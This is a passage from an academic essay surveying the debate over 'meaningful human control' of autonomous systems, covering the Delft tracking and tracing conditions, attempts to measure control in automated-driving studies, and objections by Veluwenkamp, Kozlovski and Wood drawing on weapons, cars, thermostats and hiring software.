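Davidovic also suggests that when the goal is to assign responsibility, even an arbitrary assignment of control might do, as long as it is clear. Abbink and colleagues take the opposite view in their introduction to the 2024 research handbook on meaningful human control, where they say that a person must be in control by some independent standard before the law can hold them responsible. The Delft position is stronger here, since an arbitrary assignment would produce a scapegoat.

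### Is breadth a weakness?

The handbook might have been the place to fix a definition, but its editors declined to do so. They write that they do not want to defend or settle one notion of meaningful human control, and that what it precisely requires is still an open question. They do separate two ideals behind it: keeping individuals in control and responsible within a complex system, and keeping society in control of how technology develops. That goes some way towards stating a purpose, as Davidovic asked. On vagueness they more or less accept the charge and treat it as a reason to bring several disciplines together. (Atay Kozlovski later remarked that the vagueness is intended.)

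In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2025), Calvert, a transport researcher at Delft, agrees that interpretations of the concept have diverged and that it has lacked explicit guidelines. But he argues that its breadth, "once seen as a challenge for operationalization, is actually a key strength", because narrower concepts miss part of what control involves.

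He derives nine principles from earlier work, including the tracking and tracing conditions, the distinction between proximal and distal control, the involvement of many stakeholders, and redundancy (back-ups in case something fails). Another principle concerns how the system is updated, whether by drivers and software learning from experience or by designers and regulators changing it from outside. A design team would map the people and subsystems involved, ask what each can influence, and adapt the result to its own field. For software that diagnoses patients, the team would have to specify whether the doctor, the hospital or the supplier has ultimate responsibility, and might require a doctor to approve each diagnosis before treatment.

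This checklist is helpful, but it is least developed on tracking, the most distinctive part of the Delft account. Calvert admits that tracking is harder to capture than tracing, and leaves each team to define and validate the human reasons its system should follow. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio had identified this gap five years earlier.

Calvert's reply to Mary Cummings shows the risk of treating breadth as a strength. Cummings argued in 2019 that weapons need meaningful human *certification* instead of control, because people make mistakes and machines outperform them at some tasks. Calvert replies that meaningful human control already includes certification, because the certifier is a human with a role in the chain. He may be right, but if the concept can include each alternative that a critic proposes, it becomes harder to say what it rules out, which is much of what people mean when they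 call it vague.

Neither the handbook's introduction nor the preprint of Calvert's paper cites Robbins. The Delft material that best answers his objection was written for other reasons, and most of it predates his article.

### Attempts to measure control

A good way to measure meaningful human control would be a strong reply to the charge of vagueness. Calvert describes an earlier Delft model that scores how far each person involved with an automated car can exert such control, but says research on quantifying it is still under way. Outside Delft, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends both conditions to software teams, but warns that a team can use them in practice only after translating them into observable behaviour for its own system.

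Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, analysed interviews with 99 people who drove Teslas with the "Full Self-Driving" beta software. They searched for passages that mentioned both a driving task and safety or trust, and judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted. In all 37 passages where drivers felt unsafe, the car had not done what they wanted. But in 13 of the other 54 safety passages, drivers felt safe even though it had not. One driver felt safe because they kept a foot near the accelerator to override sudden braking.

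The study shows that researchers can apply the tracking condition to a real product, but it is a weak measure of control. It covers only the driver's immediate reasons, leaves out tracing, and uses the same remarks to assess both the car's behaviour and the driver's feelings.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) combined questions with data on behaviour. In the study, 24 people from the Delft university community used a driving simulator in which an automated car overtook other traffic and sometimes steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. Driver and automation turned the wheel together in one mode, while in the other the automation gave way completely once the driver pushed hard enough. After each drive, participants rated statements based on three of the four design properties, for example that they had sufficient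 control or that the car understood their intentions.

As the researchers had predicted, the more drivers' steering conflicted with the automation's, the less they felt that the car understood them. Contrary to another prediction, drivers who reacted more slowly to the failures tended to report more control, although a slow reaction leaves less time to avoid a crash. A feeling of control may therefore be a poor guide to whether someone has it. George and colleagues present their results as preliminary evidence for a method, not as general findings about drivers, and they write that methods for testing whether a system is under meaningful human control "remain underdeveloped".

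## The dispute over tracking human reasons, from 2022

When Suryana and colleagues applied the tracking condition to Tesla drivers, they checked whether the car did what the driver wanted. Herman Veluwenkamp (2022), then at Delft, had already argued that wants and intentions are the wrong thing to track, because they can rest on mistakes. Atay Kozlovski, also at Delft, added in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) that even good reasons sometimes fail to single out a best action. Nathan Wood (2026, online November 2025) of Hamburg University of Technology denied that control requires a system to track moral reasons at all.

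### Motivating and normative reasons

A motivating reason is the consideration for which a person acts, and it may rest on a mistake. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, whether or not the person is aware of it. Veluwenkamp illustrates the difference with Alida, who takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and does not want to get wet. If it doesn't rain, she had a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one. The difference matters more with a car or weapon, which can kill someone if it acts on its user's mistakes.

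Veluwenkamp found that Delft researchers usually described motivating reasons or something close to them. Calvert and his co-authors, writing about convoys of automated lorries in 2018, used "reasons" for any factor that can motivate and explain behaviour, such as intentions and plans. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, online 2019, journal issue 2020) placed intentions, plans and norms on its scale of reasons. For Veluwenkamp, a driver's reason to turn right would be a fact, such as that the exit leads home, and not the intention to turn right. The distinction between proximal and distal reasons does not help here, because a driver can be as wrong about a long-term plan as about the next turn.

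His case for normative reasons starts from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility, on which the Delft account is based. A drug addict has strong motivating reasons, namely an irresistible desire for the drug and a belief about how to satisfy it, but she cannot act on her normative reasons to stop. If responding to motivating reasons were enough for control, addicts and people under hypnosis would have it, since they act on beliefs and desires. A theory of control over machines that relies on Fischer and Ravizza's theory for its plausibility should therefore require machines to track normative reasons.

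The 2018 text already contains part of an answer, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask a system to keep its users' beliefs in line with the facts as well as to follow their moral reasons. A system that detects children at a target corrects a commander's false belief, much as a good forecast would correct Alida's. But the normative reading fits badly with their verdict that a weapon tracks its commander's reasons even in a knowingly unlawful attack, because the prospect of military advantage motivates the commander without justifying the attack.

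One could defend that verdict with Fischer and Ravizza's modest standard, which requires only that a mechanism would respond to some good reasons. If the mechanism includes the commander, it may pass, because a strong enough reason might have persuaded her to hold fire. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven relied instead on the fit between the weapon's behaviour and her goals.

Kozlovski, also at Delft, objects that machines should not always ignore motivating reasons. Suppose a gambling addict tells a self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he will gamble away his child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but it is far from obvious that the car should refuse. It should clearly refuse if he tells it to run over a neighbour's flower bed for revenge. Kozlovski suggests that designers could use the "moral operational design domain" of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues to stop the car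 from evaluating its passenger's choice of destination. The casino case is a weaker counterexample than it seems, though, because a person's right to decide where to go may itself be a normative reason for the car to obey. Designers would still have to decide how far that right extends.

### Whose reasons are they?

The normative reading has its own problem, which Veluwenkamp develops using the philosopher Thomas Nagel's distinction between agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons. An agent-relative reason refers to the person who has it. If I should visit a woman because she is *my* mother, a stranger does not share that reason. An agent-neutral reason makes no such reference. If I should visit her because the visit would produce happiness, anyone who could produce as much happiness has an equally strong reason to do so.

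Classical utilitarians hold that all moral reasons are agent-neutral, because everyone should bring about the most happiness. Many other consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, agree. Their opponents often say that I have a reason not to steal even if my restraint leads other people to steal more, which makes the reason agent-relative.

Veluwenkamp then argues as follows:

1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
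2. In the Delft account, the tracking condition plays an important part in telling us this.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition cannot play that part.

It follows that the Delft account is incompatible with any theory on which all reasons are agent-neutral. To support the first premise, he imagines a rule that a weapon is under control if it always minimises casualties. The aim is admirable, but if the weapon killed someone unjustly, we could not use the rule to decide whom to hold responsible. For the second, he cites Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's claim that identifying the people whose reasons count helps to determine who controls a system. The third holds because, on an agent-neutral view, a reason for the operator is also a reason for the designer, so a car that responds to it is not responding to one of them rather than the other.

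According to Veluwenkamp, defenders of the account have three options. They can deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but this would commit a theory of control to one side of a large dispute in ethics. They can say that systems should track motivating reasons, which always belong to someone because they are mental states, but then they lose the support of Fischer and Ravizza's theory. Or they can give up the second premise and let the tracing condition alone determine who is responsible. He prefers the last option, under which tracking would only require a system to respond to the relevant facts and normative reasons.

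That option is close to the 2018 text, where the tracing condition links the system to a particular person. The argument shows at most that tracking cannot identify *which* person is in control. Tracking could still help to settle whether *anyone* is, since a person who understands a machine perfectly may be unable to make it respond to what matters. The option mainly weakens the scale of reasons, which was partly meant to show who controls a system.

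*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, written outside Delft, offers another reply. It adopts the normative reading for AI agents but ties the reasons to a person's roles. For example, a research leader whose agent answers her mail has a reason, as a member of her institution, to protect unpublished work. The reply works only where someone has such a role.

### When reasons do not settle the choice

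Kozlovski takes an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a person must choose between careers in law and as a clarinettist. There may be good reasons for each, and perhaps neither is better. If they were exactly equal in value, tossing a coin would be a rational way to choose, but they do not seem exactly equal either. Kozlovski calls this "reasons underdetermination" and thinks it is common. More information or computing power would not remove it.

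He reads the tracking condition as requiring a system to identify the relevant reasons, weigh them against each other and act on the result, which is a problem if the weighing has no result. He imagines an officer who must respond to a mutiny over unpaid wages. Officers' responses to mutinies have ranged from negotiating with the mutineers to executing them, and the officer has to trade off justice against expedience, and deterrence against reconciliation. A program could assign each consideration a number and calculate the best response, but the precision would be artificial, because there is no common unit for measuring them.

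Switching to normative reasons does not help, since these are often the ones that leave a choice open. Kozlovski also suspects that the scale of reasons depends on a similar false precision, because it gives each reason a "proximity value". This reading does not fit the text well, because Mecacci and Santoni de Sio rank reasons by how closely they influence behaviour, not by how much they weigh. They also accept that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a car should track. But Kozlovski is right that the scale gives no guidance when two reasons at the same level conflict, as justice and expedience may.

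The 2018 text supports a more general reply, because its account of tracking does not require a uniquely best action. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define tracking by how a system's behaviour would change if the facts or reasons changed, and they require "sufficient" responsiveness, with the level depending on the context. For example, a care robot should respond more readily to signs of distress than a robot in a shop. A program that advised the officer could meet this standard if it ruled out cruel responses and changed its advice when the situation changed. This leaves open who chooses among the acceptable options. A program that always settled such cases in the same way would in effect apply a policy that nobody had adopted.

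An objection to the tracing condition begins with the example of Herbert, an executive who has the final say over hiring at his company. He gives a job to Abigail and rejects April, who complains that he discriminated against her because of her ethnicity. If Herbert interviewed and ranked the candidates himself, an investigating panel could find him responsible in several senses. He may deserve blame (accountability), he can explain the decision (answerability), and the decision may express his own values (attributability).

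In a variant that Kozlovski takes from Baum and colleagues, Herbert follows a recommendation from hiring software that is biased against Black women. The software is accredited, so he has good grounds to trust it, but it does not explain its recommendations. He does not know that he is discriminating, cannot explain why the software rejected April, and did not act on any prejudice of his own. Kozlovski concludes that he is not directly responsible in any of these senses.

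Having software explain its recommendations is a common remedy, and it might have revealed the bias. But even if the software were fair, Abigail and April might have such different strengths that neither was the better candidate. The software might truthfully report that it chose Abigail for her experience. Herbert would still not know why her experience outweighed April's strengths, because it did not outweigh them. Kozlovski gives the example of a meal planner that recommends a banana over a pear because bananas are creamy, but adds that creamy fruit is no better than sweet fruit. The stakes are higher for a doctor whose software recommends giving an organ to one patient rather than another. She might be able to confirm that the software used no bad reasons, which could be enough for accountability. To answer for the choice, she would also need to know which trade-offs the designers built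 in. If she finds the choice perplexing, she may stop questioning the software.

As worded in 2018, however, the tracing condition requires someone to understand what a system can do and what effects it may have, not why it produced each result. People who settle a matter by tossing a coin are responsible for choosing that method, and so are hospital managers who knowingly let software settle close cases. Santoni de Sio's 2024 book, which Kozlovski quotes, makes the related point that explainable algorithms are neither necessary nor sufficient to close responsibility gaps. These replies are better at identifying whom to blame than at explaining a decision to the people it affects. The patient who did not get the organ could find out who approved the software, but perhaps not why it favoured someone else.

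Kozlovski suggests three possible remedies and leaves the details to later research:

- Designers could make systems detect these cases and refer them to a person.
- They could build in a way of settling them. One method is to adopt a more precise standard of comparison, even if the choice of standard is arbitrary. Another draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that people can commit themselves to an option and thereby create a new reason to choose it.
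- They could look for ways to achieve control that do not centre on reasons. He thinks this might work for tracing in some systems, but not for tracking.

Referring the choice to a person fits the Delft account best, because someone then makes the decision knowingly. But a car in traffic may have no time for this, and if such cases are as common as Kozlovski believes, the software would save people much less work.

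### Wood's case against tracking

Wood argues that people control many things that cannot track moral reasons. He imagines a smart thermostat that senses how warm he feels and keeps his office at what feels to him like 72°F (about 22°C). A colleague who is coming to a meeting may fall ill if the room is cold, so Wood has a moral reason to keep it warm. But he forgets and wears a thick sweater, and the thermostat cools the room in response. Wood says that he has failed in his duty to his colleague, but that the thermostat is still under his meaningful control, even if he can change its settings only early in the morning.

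Wood then considers someone who fires a gun blindly into the air. The shooter controls the gun, and uses it negligently and criminally, but does not control where the bullets land. Wood argues that if uncertainty about where they land removed control over the weapon, a gust of wind would remove it too. He adds that international law does not require weapons to track reasons, because weapons do not make decisions.

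Wood's own proposal, like Roorda's, relies on limits that people set before launch. He describes an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations to tell tanks from cars, but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. Its users can keep it away from farmland and building sites, or send it out at night, when farmers are unlikely to be working. They can also make it switch itself off after an hour, require several sensors to agree before it fires, and give it a list of markings that it must not attack. Wood compares a case where it still hits a bulldozer to that of a soldier who throws a grenade at enemies in a building, knowing that civilians might be inside, and who controls the grenade but not everything that follows.

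Wood also says that some versions of meaningful human control, those of Article 36 and Human Rights Watch, amount to a "ban in disguise". He argues that their demand for control over individual attacks would rule out existing anti-missile systems that often work without human supervision. The charge does not apply to the Delft account, which makes no such demand and which Wood credits with giving the concept a solid philosophical basis. The word "disguise" also doesn't fit Human Rights Watch well, since it openly called for a ban.

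### Is the thermostat a counterexample?

It would be one if the device itself had to recognise every moral reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven invite this reading when they say that current robotic systems cannot track the reasoning required by international law. But they apply the tracking condition to the whole socio-technical system, which here includes Wood as well as the thermostat. If he had remembered his colleague, he could have chosen a warmer setting that morning. The system can therefore respond to the reason, even though it failed to that day. Fischer and Ravizza's standard allows for such lapses, since otherwise nobody would be responsible for forgetting something. The Delft account is therefore consistent with Wood's view that he was in control and at fault.

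The answer changes if the colleague announces the visit at noon, when Wood can no longer adjust the thermostat. If Wood also has no other way to warm the room or move the meeting, nothing in the system can respond to the new reason. He then seems to lack control in this respect, and it seems wrong to blame him unless he should have expected visitors. If Wood did not know that wearing a sweater would make the thermostat cool the room, the problem would be with tracing, because he would not understand what his machine does. The thermostat is therefore not a counterexample to the tracking condition as the 2018 text applies it.

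The gun is a harder case because nobody can redirect a bullet in response to the people below, but the Delft account can still hold the shooter responsible by tracing the harm back to the decision to fire, as it does with a drunk driver. Wood accepts that the shooter has no meaningful control over where the bullets land, which is the control that matters to the people below. The example is also hard to reconcile with his later claim that merely deploying a machine is not enough for control, and that users must know how to use it properly. The shooter may know how to aim, but a concept of control that covers blind firing does little to distinguish careful from reckless use.

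The disagreement about the anti-tank weapon is smaller than Wood suggests. The 2018 text suggests a separate lane for automated cars, and keeping a weapon away from bulldozers applies the same idea. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had doubts about unsupervised weapons in unstructured environments, and one of their conditions for accepting future weapons was that people use them only in the right kind of operation.

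Wood and the Delft account differ when the situation changes after launch. If families flee across the area on tractors at night and nobody can recall the weapon, Wood would say that the commander still controls it, and would ask whether she took sensible precautions. On the Delft account, the system can no longer respond to a fact of great moral importance, so control depends on how unlikely the commander had made such an event. A one-hour limit might be enough in an empty desert but insufficient near a town.

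Wood also keeps more of the tracking condition than he admits. He writes that limits on a weapon make it "track ever closer to human deployers' aims and intent". This replaces moral reasons with the user's aims, so Veluwenkamp's objection applies. If a commander orders a weapon to destroy every armoured vehicle in a certain square because she wrongly believes that they all belong to the enemy, a weapon that obeys her perfectly will also destroy the ones that don't.

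Wood's distinction between "will-extending" and "will-offloading" systems is more useful. A will-extending system carries out a decision that a competent user has already made, as the anti-tank weapon does when its user has chosen the area, the time and the type of target. With a will-offloading system, people let the machine decide for them. His main example is software that recommends targets. People tend to trust its advice, which shapes their thinking because they see it before they have formed their own view. They may then lose meaningful control even though a human approves every strike. He does not think all such software has this effect, since much depends on its design and on how armed forces train their staff.

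Herbert is in this position when he rejects April on the software's advice. The distinction also supports Ekelhof's worry about intelligence software. But one operation can involve both kinds of system. If a commander sends the anti-tank weapon to an area only because a program recommended it, the weapon extends a decision that she never really made.
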